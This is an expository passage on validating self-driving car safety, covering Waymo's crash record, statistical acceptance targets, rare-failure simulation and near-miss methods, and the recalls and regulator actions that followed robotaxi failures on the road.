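Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate in their data, they would have expected 1.1 and had a 33% chance of seeing none, so the result is very weak evidence that the driverless cars had a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

Waymo's vehicles have since been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data*, a news report on the company's record in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove away. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

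Waymo's record on fatal crashes may be close to the threshold for showing that its fleet is safer than human drivers. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national figure of 1.2 deaths, partly because a collision between two vehicles counts once for each of them. At the study's rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 2% chance of one or fewer, a 6% chance of two or fewer, and a 15% chance of three or fewer. By the usual 5% standard, the difference would be significant if Waymo had one fatal crash, but not if it had two.

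For the cities and years in the data, there is little doubt that Waymo's vehicles have fewer injury crashes and fewer airbag-deployment crashes than human drivers. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, although it rests on only three crashes. The fatality rate remains uncertain, and the mileage provides almost no information about disasters involving many vehicles.

These totals also do not measure how well the vehicles handle rare situations. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's figures, and in most of the rear-end crashes in the IIHS study, the other driver hit the Waymo. A vehicle could become much worse at handling hand-held stop signs without any visible effect on such a total.

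### From ISO 21448 to a number

ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion for residual risk but leaves the choice of number to the developer. As Koopman and Widen explain, the standard takes its definition of safety from ISO 26262, which refers to risk that society would judge unacceptable. The developer has to turn this into something engineers can test, and one way is to work backwards from accident statistics. The percentages below are invented.

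1. Take the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and demand a tenfold improvement. The vehicle may then cause 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles.
2. Divide this budget among the hazards. Failing to stop at a stop sign might get a tenth of it, or 0.012 deaths per 100 million miles.
3. Estimate how often the behaviour leads to a death. Suppose that another road user is in the way 10% of the time, that nobody manages to prevent the collision in 10% of those cases, and that 1% of the collisions are fatal. One failure in 10,000 then causes a death.
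4. Divide the budget by that fraction. The vehicle may fail to stop about once per 830,000 miles.
5. Apply the 3/n rule. The developer must drive about 2.5 million miles without a single failure to stop to show this with 95% confidence.

The final figure is a validation target, the amount of evidence the developer needs in order to show that the vehicle meets the acceptance criterion. It is much smaller than 275 million miles because engineers count missed stops instead of deaths.

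The saving depends on the third step. Developers estimate those percentages from familiar situations, and the estimates may be badly wrong for unfamiliar ones. At a worker's hand-held sign, for instance, people are very likely to be in the road. The second step also assumes the developer can list the hazards. If the tail is long, part of the budget has to be set aside for unlisted hazards, and there is no obvious way to decide how much.

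People also disagree about how much safer than human drivers automated vehicles need to be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 argument that a 10% improvement on human drivers should be enough for deployment. They also cite a 2018 survey in which respondents would tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

| Safety target | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
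|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers | 1.2 | 250 million |
| 10% fewer deaths | 1.08 | 280 million |
| Five times as safe | 0.24 | 1.25 billion |
| A hundred times as safe | 0.012 | 25 billion |

### Is lower total risk enough?

All of these targets concern net risk, which compares the total harm from the vehicles with the total harm from human drivers. Engineers say the vehicles have a positive risk balance when they do no more harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen accept this condition as necessary but not sufficient.

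Their main concern is that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman imagines a country in which autonomous vehicles cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding vehicle that ran a red light. He stresses that he does not expect this to happen. The example shows that most people care about who dies and why, as well as how many.

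The objection matters especially for rare situations. Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people over some distance, one of whom uses a wheelchair, while an automated fleet kills 50 over the same distance, ten of whom use wheelchairs. The fleet kills half as many people overall but ten times as many wheelchair users. A developer who looked only at total deaths would have no reason to investigate.

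Koopman instead proposes several minimum requirements, and exceeding one would not make up for failing another. The vehicle would have to match human drivers on total harm, avoid increasing the risk to any identifiable group, obey traffic laws unless it had a good reason not to, and drive at least as defensively as a competent professional. A vehicle can fail some of these requirements without crashing. Streetsblog points out that crash statistics leave out vehicles that block emergency services or drive past stopped school buses.

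Defenders of net risk as a measure can reply that extra requirements may delay a technology that saves lives, and that the main crash categories show no shift of risk from passengers to people outside the vehicle. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which is good evidence against a general shift. Risk could still be higher for a smaller group, such as road workers or wheelchair users, because Waymo's published categories do not separate them.

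Counting deaths would take far too long to answer the question for such groups. If a group accounts for 1% of road deaths, a fleet would have to drive about 25 billion miles without killing anyone in that group to show that it was no more dangerous to them than human drivers are. At Waymo's pace in the second quarter of 2026, that would take about 125 years.

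## Estimating rare failures by simulation and from near misses

Simulated miles cost far less than real ones, and simulated crashes injure nobody. But in a faithful simulation of ordinary traffic, failures are as rare as they are on the road, so a developer still has to simulate many miles to observe them. Some methods reduce the miles needed by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then adjusting the estimated failure rate to account for the change. Others start from near misses and estimate how often one would turn into a crash.

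### The cost of plain random simulation

Let μ be the probability that one simulated run ends in a failure. In plain random simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, the developer draws n runs from a model of ordinary traffic and divides the number of failures by n. The typical error, as a fraction of μ, is

√[(1 − μ) / (nμ)], or about 1/√(nμ) when μ is small.

Since nμ is the expected number of failures, estimating μ with an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/μ runs. If μ is one in a million, that is 100 million runs. At ten seconds of computing per run, one computer would need about 32 years and a thousand computers about 12 days. A safer vehicle requires more runs, because halving μ doubles the number needed.

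### Importance sampling

Most of those runs are wasted on uneventful traffic. Importance sampling replaces the ordinary distribution of conditions, p(x), with another distribution, q(x), under which failures are common. Let I(x) be 1 if conditions x lead to a failure and 0 if they don't. Then

μ = Σ I(x) · p(x) = Σ I(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x).

The last expression is the average of I(x) · p(x)/q(x) over runs drawn from q. The developer can therefore draw n runs from q and calculate

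estimate of μ = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) weights each failure. If q makes a condition a thousand times more common than it is on the road, each failure under that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives nonzero probability to every condition under which the vehicle can fail.

Suppose that the car ahead brakes hard in one ordinary run out of 10,000, and that the vehicle under test then crashes 1% of the time. It never crashes otherwise, so μ is one in a million. The developer makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the runs:

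| | Ordinary traffic, p | Test traffic, q | Weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| It does not | 0.9999 | 0.5 | About 2 |

In 20,000 runs, the car ahead brakes hard about 10,000 times and the vehicle crashes about 100 times. The estimated crash probability per run is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million, with an error of about 10%. Plain simulation would have needed 5,000 times as many runs for the same error.

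### Learning where the failures are

The example is easy because the developer knew that hard braking causes the crashes. With a real system, a program has to find the dangerous conditions itself.

Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. The program first simulates ordinary traffic and keeps the tenth of the runs in which the vehicle came closest to another road user. It then makes small changes to these runs, such as braking slightly later, and again keeps the closest tenth. If six such steps lead to a collision, the estimated probability of the collision is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the runs at each step were independent, about 32,000 runs in total would be enough for a 10% error. In practice, the changed runs resemble the ones they came from, so the program needs more.

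Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard cut-offs with a gradual penalty. Let f(x) be a safety score, with failure at or below some value γ. At each stage, the method samples safe runs with a probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(−β[f(x) − γ]),

while failures keep their full weight p(x). At β = 0 this is ordinary traffic, and as β grows the safe runs fade out until only failures remain. The method compares each stage with the next to estimate how much of the total probability is left, and multiplies the ratios. These comparisons are accurate only if neighbouring stages overlap, so a neural network reshapes both distributions to look alike. The method also uses the slope of f to find which small change makes a run more dangerous. In theory its cost grows with (log μ)², so going from one failure in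 a thousand to one in a million makes the estimate four times as expensive, compared with a thousand times for plain simulation.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator runs and repeated every experiment ten times. The errors below are square roots of their published mean squared errors.

| Task | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
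|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a rocket in gusts of wind | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing game, first driver | About 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, second driver | About 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The new method did best on every task, but errors of 35% and 48% are still large, and none of the tasks involves traffic. On the hill task, splitting did worse than plain simulation because the failures form a very irregular region. The racing result is the most relevant to the long tail because the two drivers, both neural networks, have almost the same average score (903 and 899), yet one fails badly about two and a half times as often as the other.

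Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The weight of each run was an obstacle because it is a product with one factor for every decision by every simulated driver. Eight drivers who each decide ten times a second make 2,400 decisions in 30 seconds. If q differs from p by just 10% at each decision, randomly up or down, the weights typically vary by a factor of more than a hundred, and a few runs dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng mention this variance as a reason many methods handle only short scenes with few road users.

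Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by changing very little. All the simulated drivers normally follow a model based on recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that the most threatening vehicle does something dangerous, such as cutting in. Every other factor in the product stays at 1. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives a higher reward when the final estimate varies less. To address the curse of rarity, the researchers delete every moment at which no crash was close, usually more than 99% of the data, which is why they call the learning "dense".

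They counted how many tests it took until a 90% confidence interval lay within 30% of the estimated crash rate:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres of two-lane motorway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 kilometres of three-lane motorway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| A German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
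| Real car on a motorway test track, simulated traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track, simulated traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The last two speed-ups must have been calculated, since nobody drove a real car through 25 million tests. The first is better supported, because Feng and colleagues also ran about 234 million ordinary simulations of that motorway, and the two methods agreed on the crash rate. At the reported rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, those simulations contained about 37 crashes, which is enough to roughly check the overall crash rate but not the rates of rarer types of crash.

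### Missed failure regions

Suppose the vehicle that crashes when the car ahead brakes hard also fails to see tyres lying in the road. In ordinary traffic, three runs in a million contain such a tyre but no hard braking by the car ahead. The vehicle hits the tyre every time, so the true failure probability is four in a million. The developer doesn't know about the tyres and uses the same q as before.

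Since q halves the share of runs without hard braking, a tyre now appears in 1.5 runs per million, and the chance of seeing one in 20,000 runs is about 3%. The other 97% of the time, the developer sees about 100 crashes, all caused by braking, and reports a crash rate of one in a million with an error of 10%, when the true rate is four in a million. If a tyre does appear, that one crash has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, 25 times too high. The estimate is therefore almost never close to the true rate, although it is right on average.

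Arief, Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020). Suppose X is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if X is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. A developer who knows only about the upper region centres q on γ. With any practical number of runs, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper region alone, and the error calculated from the runs remains modest. For γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the developer would report about 3 failures in 100,000 when the true figure is about 138, because only about one in 800 billion runs drawn from q would land in the lower region.

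The same thing happened in their experiments. In a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions, a simple search method found only one. It underestimated the failure probability by about 50% but usually reported an error below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30–40% too low. Feng and colleagues had the same problem when they trained their network on the traffic it was generating. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that kept exploring.

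Arief and colleagues protect against missed failure regions by calculating an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of a best estimate. They assume that making conditions more extreme never makes a failing run safe. For example, if the vehicle crashes when the car ahead brakes at a certain strength, it also crashes when that car brakes harder. If a run is safe, all milder runs must therefore be safe too, and the method counts everything not proved safe as a possible failure. A neural network learns a smoother outline that contains this whole region of possible failures, and the method samples around every point where the region comes closest to ordinary conditions.

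They tested this on a vehicle following another for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes in the leader's acceleration. Plain simulation produced no crash in 10,000 runs. They report that checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds with their method, compared with 3.7 months with plain simulation.

The assumption is more plausible for braking than for perception. A network may detect a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 40 metres but not at 30, so a safe run at one distance does not show that the car would be safe at another. Arief and colleagues accept that their guarantee does not cover such cases, and suggest looking for a transformation of the inputs that would restore the required order.

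Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence after a limited number of runs. The assurance company DNV explains their method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. A statistical model first learns roughly where safe conditions end and dangerous ones begin. The tests then come from a "defensive mixture",

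q(x) = α · g(x) + (1 − α) · p(x),

where g concentrates on the dangerous region and the rest is ordinary traffic. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), so a surprise cannot distort the estimate without limit. In tests on adaptive cruise control and on a drone, the bounds were tighter than those from plain simulation.

A mixture limits the error from missing a failure region, but it can still miss one. The braking example used a defensive mixture with α = 0.5 and missed the tyres 97% of the time. Without assuming anything about where failures lie, its developer could claim with 95% confidence only that missed regions add at most 300 failures per million runs. This is the 3/n bound, doubled because only half of the runs were ordinary traffic. A tighter guarantee requires an assumption about the failures, such as the one Arief and colleagues make.

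Other recent work aims to find more of the failure regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of several sampling distributions and accurately estimates failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Engineers in industry already use methods such as subset simulation, according to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that included practitioners. The practitioners said the large number of variables in a driving scenario is a key limitation.

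### A commercial lorry

Many published tests use simple driving models, which crash too easily to show whether a method for finding failures works on a good system. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving lorry from Torc Robotics. In the simulations, another vehicle cut in ahead of the lorry, and the researchers added random errors to the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. The commercial software did not crash in 2,000 random runs, while the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic that Arief and colleagues had used for their test vehicle, crashed in 40% of its runs.

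Two guided searches then found crashes. One used reinforcement learning to choose the position errors and caused a crash in about 95% of its 300 evaluation runs, but the crashes were similar and required very improbable errors. The other trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on increasingly dangerous error patterns. It caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but they were more varied and more probable. The researchers calculated that the lorry could not have braked in time in four of the nine and that the planner was at fault in the other five. Each search also needed 1,000 training runs, but the total was still lower than in the random test.

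Warner and colleagues do not give a crash rate, because their methods sample failures in proportion to how likely they are without calculating the normalizing constant, which is the crash probability. The 2,000 random runs without a crash show only that the crash probability is below about 0.15% for this scenario and error model.

That error model is also the main reason for caution. The position errors are normally distributed around the true position, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. Warner and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, and argue that a vehicle whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That may hold for errors of this kind, but the model does not cover cases where a network fails to detect the other vehicle at all.

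### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and extreme value theory offers a way to get from one to the other. The theory came up with methods for floods and other extremes that nobody has yet observed, and it needs no crash in the data. In traffic, it works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of closeness. A common one is time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A crash corresponds to zero.
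2. Set a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep the closest moment of every encounter that goes below it.
3. Let y be how far each near miss went past the threshold. For a strict enough threshold, the theory says that y approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution,

   Pr(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

4. Estimate the scale σ and the shape ξ from the near misses.
5. Let d be the distance from the threshold to a crash, here 1.5 seconds. The crash rate is the rate of near misses multiplied by Pr(Y > d).

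The shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ), and if ξ is negative, the tail ends at y = σ/|ξ|.

Suppose that a vehicle has one near miss per 1,000 miles and that σ is 0.2 seconds. The shape then makes an enormous difference:

| Shape, ξ | Share of near misses that become crashes | Miles per crash |
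|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 98 | 98,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 | 270,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.8 million |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 billion |
| −0.2 | None | No crash, ever |

With 100 near misses from 100,000 miles of driving, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data would be compatible with every row of the table. With 10,000, it falls to about 0.01, and the estimated crash rate is accurate to within about 20%. Collecting that many near misses takes 10 million miles, about a quarter of what the developer would need to reach the same precision by counting crashes. This saving is much smaller than the speed-ups in simulation, and it depends on the tail keeping the same shape from near misses through to crashes.

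There is some evidence that extreme value theory can estimate collision frequency from near misses. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) applied the theory to data from a field test of 250,000 kilometres, and their estimate for rear-end collisions was reasonable compared with crash statistics. This result covers only one type of crash, the one to which the method seems best suited, because drivers follow each other at every distance from comfortable to dangerous.

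The result also depends on the measure of closeness. Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that a different measure led to significantly different conclusions from the same kind of data. An earlier comparison by the Swedish group, *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, favoured measuring how close a vehicle comes to the point where a collision is inevitable, rather than to the collision itself. This makes sense physically, because half a second before impact at motorway speed, braking can't prevent the crash. Encounters that get that close are already crashes, so the data thin out before the time to collision reaches zero.

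*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies a related measure to field data from Volvo cars. This measure, the brake threat number, compares the braking a driver needs with the braking available. The paper also proposes a more systematic way to set the threshold. Setting it is difficult because a loose threshold includes ordinary driving, while a strict one leaves little data. Betschinske and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier studies that the estimates are sensitive to the measure and to other choices in the analysis.

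Researchers can also combine simulation with near-miss analysis. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits the same kind of tail to near misses in simulated traffic.

### The pedestrian who is never detected

Extrapolating from near misses to crashes works only if both have the same cause. When a vehicle follows too closely, for example, a slightly later reaction turns a comfortable stop into a near miss, and an even later one turns it into a crash, so a developer can see the safety margin shrink.

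Extrapolating from near misses can underestimate the risk of hitting a pedestrian the network never detects. Suppose a vehicle meets a million pedestrians crossing the road. It detects 999,999 of them and stops with several seconds to spare, but it never detects the last one, perhaps a person in an unusual costume, and drives on at full speed. The 999,999 stops measure how well the vehicle brakes for people it detects. A tail fitted to them could imply one crash in a trillion crossings, and the fit would look the same whether the network missed one pedestrian in a million or one in ten thousand.

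Some failures to detect a pedestrian end in a near miss, because the pedestrian jumps aside or has already crossed the vehicle's path. If nine pedestrians escape for every one who is hit, these near misses help the estimate a little, because they are more common than the crashes. But they are still about as rare as the detection failures themselves, and a few of them would hardly affect a curve fitted to thousands of ordinary close stops.

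A vehicle may not record near misses with people its perception network fails to detect. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) estimates crash risk from near misses in Waymo's sensor data, and the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes later work of this kind in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These studies measure the risk on a stretch of road, and such data are useful for that. Testing the perception network in the same way would be a problem, because the vehicle cannot calculate a time to collision for a person missing from its list of objects. Roadside cameras or human reviewers would have to identify the missing people.

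Some perception failures may have a better measure of closeness. The network probably detects a partly hidden pedestrian later when less of the body shows, so a developer could extrapolate from late detections to missed ones. This would not help with a scooter rider whom the network confidently labels as a pedestrian at every distance, because its output does not gradually get worse.

Multilevel splitting has the same weakness in simulation. If the safety score is the distance to the nearest road user, the search moves toward closer and closer stops, but the score does not steer it toward scenarios where the pedestrian wears a costume.

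### What the estimates take for granted

Every simulation method here needs a distribution p(x) that gives the frequency of each set of conditions. The estimate is only as accurate as this distribution is in the dangerous region, where the developer has few recordings to base it on. If hard braking in the earlier example occurs three times as often as the developer assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, however many simulations the developer runs.

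Heavy tails make such mistakes larger. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws. A quantity with the same average and standard deviation that follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail, does so about once in 1,500 draws. The two curves look similar over the range that a small dataset covers, but the probabilities differ by a factor of more than 2,000 in the tail, where the crashes happen. Arief and colleagues use normal distributions for the leading driver's behaviour, partly because their method relies on light tails.

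The simulator must also make the same mistakes as the real perception network. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* calls a faithful simulation environment "a challenge on its own". It also explains that a crash usually requires a lasting error, because if glare hides a vehicle for only one frame, the tracking software will very likely fill the gap.

Suppose a network misses a certain kind of pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the vehicle hits the person only after 20 misses in a row. A simulator that treats the frames as independent gives a collision probability of 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. A simulator in which half of the misses come from people the network never detects gives a probability of about one in 200. Both simulators reproduce the measured miss rate of 1%. A developer who renders full camera images does not have to model the errors separately, but has to show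 that the network responds to the rendered scenes as it does to real ones.

Feng and colleagues describe traffic by the positions, speeds and manoeuvres of vehicles. They list six layers that a complete model would contain, including weather, roadworks and road signs, but mainly cover two, moving objects and road geometry. Their model does not include a worker with a hand-held stop sign, for example. They therefore present the method as a test of how the vehicle behaves in traffic. Extending it to other layers would require large amounts of recorded data, which would again lack rare cases.

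Any situation outside the model has a probability of zero in the calculation. Sinha and colleagues assume that the model of the operating domain is given, so that "all failures are in the modeled domain by definition". They warn that a gap between the model and reality could lead to overconfidence, and suggest looking for unfamiliar inputs after deployment or calculating the worst case over a range of similar models. Even a small gap can matter, as their hill-climbing example shows. Other researchers had formally proved that the controller would succeed from every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. Adding a tiny random starting speed led to the 1.6 failures per 100,000 in the table.

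Situations missing from a simulation can easily cause more failures than all those it includes. Suppose that simulation puts the failure probability at one in 100 million encounters, with an error of 10%. If one encounter in 10,000 is of a type the simulation leaves out, and the vehicle mishandles 1% of those, this adds one failure per million encounters. The true rate is then about a hundred times the estimate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report a failure rate without evidence that it reflects what happens in the real world.

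### Known types of situation

Simulated estimates are still useful for types of situation that developers know about, because road miles often give no estimate at all for these. In an earlier example, a vehicle met a wheelchair user crossing at night 10 times per million miles. If the vehicle failed in one in 100,000 of these encounters, it would fail once per 10 billion miles, and a fleet would have to drive a trillion miles to see 100 failures. Plain simulation would need 10 million runs, and a guided method perhaps thousands.

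A developer can also repeat 91,000 simulated runs for each new version of the software, whereas a fleet has to start collecting miles again. Errors in the traffic model matter less when comparing two versions, since both are tested with the same model, but an update could still make the vehicle worse at something the model leaves out.

The assumptions can at least be inspected. As DNV points out, a developer who states them can say how likely failure is if they hold, which is more informative than reporting no failures in a sample. For the wheelchair user, the developer can estimate exposure from fleet recordings and compare simulated crossings with filmed ones, event by event, as with generated test scenes. The developer can't do this for a type of situation that is in neither the recordings nor the model.

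## Finding and fixing rare cases after deployment

A fleet carrying passengers can still encounter types of situation that appear in neither the recordings nor the simulator. Developers can then fix the system to handle them next time. In the post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman calls this process "drive/fail/fix" and warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way.

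### The ceiling

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cases in which a vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. In a billion miles of testing, which he put at about 25 round trips on every road in the world, the developer in the first case would see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second case, the developer would see only 1% of the kinds, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

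Domains A and B both start with an average of one hazard per 100,000 miles, divided equally among 10 types in A and 100,000 in B. If a developer repairs each type when it first appears, A should be free of hazards after ten repairs and about 3 million miles. In B, 100 repairs would increase the average distance between hazards only from 100,000 miles to about 100,100. Halving B's hazard rate would take 50,000 repairs and about 7 billion miles, or 35 years at the pace of Waymo's fleet in the second quarter of 2026.

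Real roads presumably have some hazards of both kinds. If one domain contained all the hazards of A and B, a vehicle would start with one hazard per 50,000 miles. Repairs over the first 3 million miles would roughly double that distance, and the next 100 repairs would hardly change it. This is the ceiling Koopman describes, though it is only a practical limit because more driving always reveals something. A developer who extrapolated from the early progress would greatly overestimate later improvement.

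Repairs can also introduce new faults. Each repair in B removes a hazard that occurs once per 10 billion miles. If one repair in a hundred introduced a fault that occurs once per 100 million miles, the new faults would on average cancel out the progress.

### How much one repair covers

These calculations assume that each repair fixes exactly one type of hazard. But a network that learns to avoid one kind of lost cargo may also avoid many others. Suppose that B's 100,000 types form equal groups, and that a repair prompted by any one type fixes its whole group. After 10 million miles, the results would be:

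| Types fixed by each repair | Repairs made | Hazards removed | Miles per remaining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1% | 100,100 |
| 100 | 95 | 10% | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 63% | 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 billion |

In the last row, B has effectively become A. The ceiling therefore depends on both the roads and how well repairs generalise. A repair that makes the vehicle stop for any large solid object could cover thousands of types, while one that teaches it to recognise a particular carnival float may cover only that float.

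Koopman warns that new training data may not fix a bad behaviour. He speculates that end-to-end networks make this problem worse, because it can be hard to work out which examples would change what the network has learned.

### What went wrong on the road

Robotaxis have now driven enough that we can compare this argument with experience. Much of the evidence comes from recall reports, which manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means new software or new limits on where it may drive.

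Austin's school district documented 19 occasions on which Waymo's vehicles illegally passed its buses (Michigan Public, 2025). In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the vehicle and was still in the road. Waymo told the district that it had fixed the software, but the district listed at least five violations after that, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

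Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes vehicles that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then started moving again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. These vehicles had evidently reacted to the bus. Koopman also cites a March 2026 Wired report that the district had tried unsuccessfully to help train the vehicles.

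Outsiders can't easily tell whether the same repair kept failing or each repair fixed only part of the problem. NHTSA is investigating several errors: passing a bus that is about to load or unload, passing one that is doing so or has nearly finished, and passing one while its stop arm is out. A repair for one of these errors might not prevent the others.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports. That day, Waymo used weather information and map changes to restrict where and when its vehicles could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy.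 It recalled 3,791 systems and estimated that all of them had the defect.

A month later, another empty vehicle got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before forecasters issued a flash flood advisory. It didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. The restriction reduced how often vehicles encountered predicted floods, but they still needed to respond correctly to any others.

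Waymo began offering the public motorway rides in November 2025, according to Fox News. On 19 April 2026, its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks near Phoenix five times. The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven vehicles drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the vehicles had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

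Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the regulator's recall entry. But by mid-November, three vehicles had entered closed roadworks in Burlingame on separate occasions, and California had banned Waymo from its motorways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the state called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety".

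Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed motorway lanes, and the other for failing to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. The second error closely resembles Koopman's example of the construction worker with a stop sign, where the vehicle has to keep waiting after it has stopped.

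The search rules for Waymo's 2025 benchmark covered construction zones and people in uniform directing traffic, so its recordings included some of both, though they may still have lacked particular layouts or gestures.

During a rare power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis blocked streets and Waymo paused its service, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The article does not explain why the vehicles stopped. A traffic light without power is a familiar object in an unusual state, so the network may have recognised it correctly and still needed help deciding what to do.

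### The regulator's letter

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless vehicles about interference with police and other emergency workers. He reported that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He wrote that "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the failures a "functional insufficiency", a term that ISO 21448 also uses.

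Unlike Koopman, Morrison uses "edge case" to mean something rare, but both reject rarity as an excuse for handling a situation badly. One driver may go months without encountering an emergency scene, but a fleet that drives 3.8 million miles a week in large cities will encounter them regularly.

Morrison promised to meet developers by the end of the month and said the agency would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the agency would punish them. On 31 July, NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) described a process, begun in March, to set performance requirements for automated driving. The document contained no specific rule for emergency scenes.

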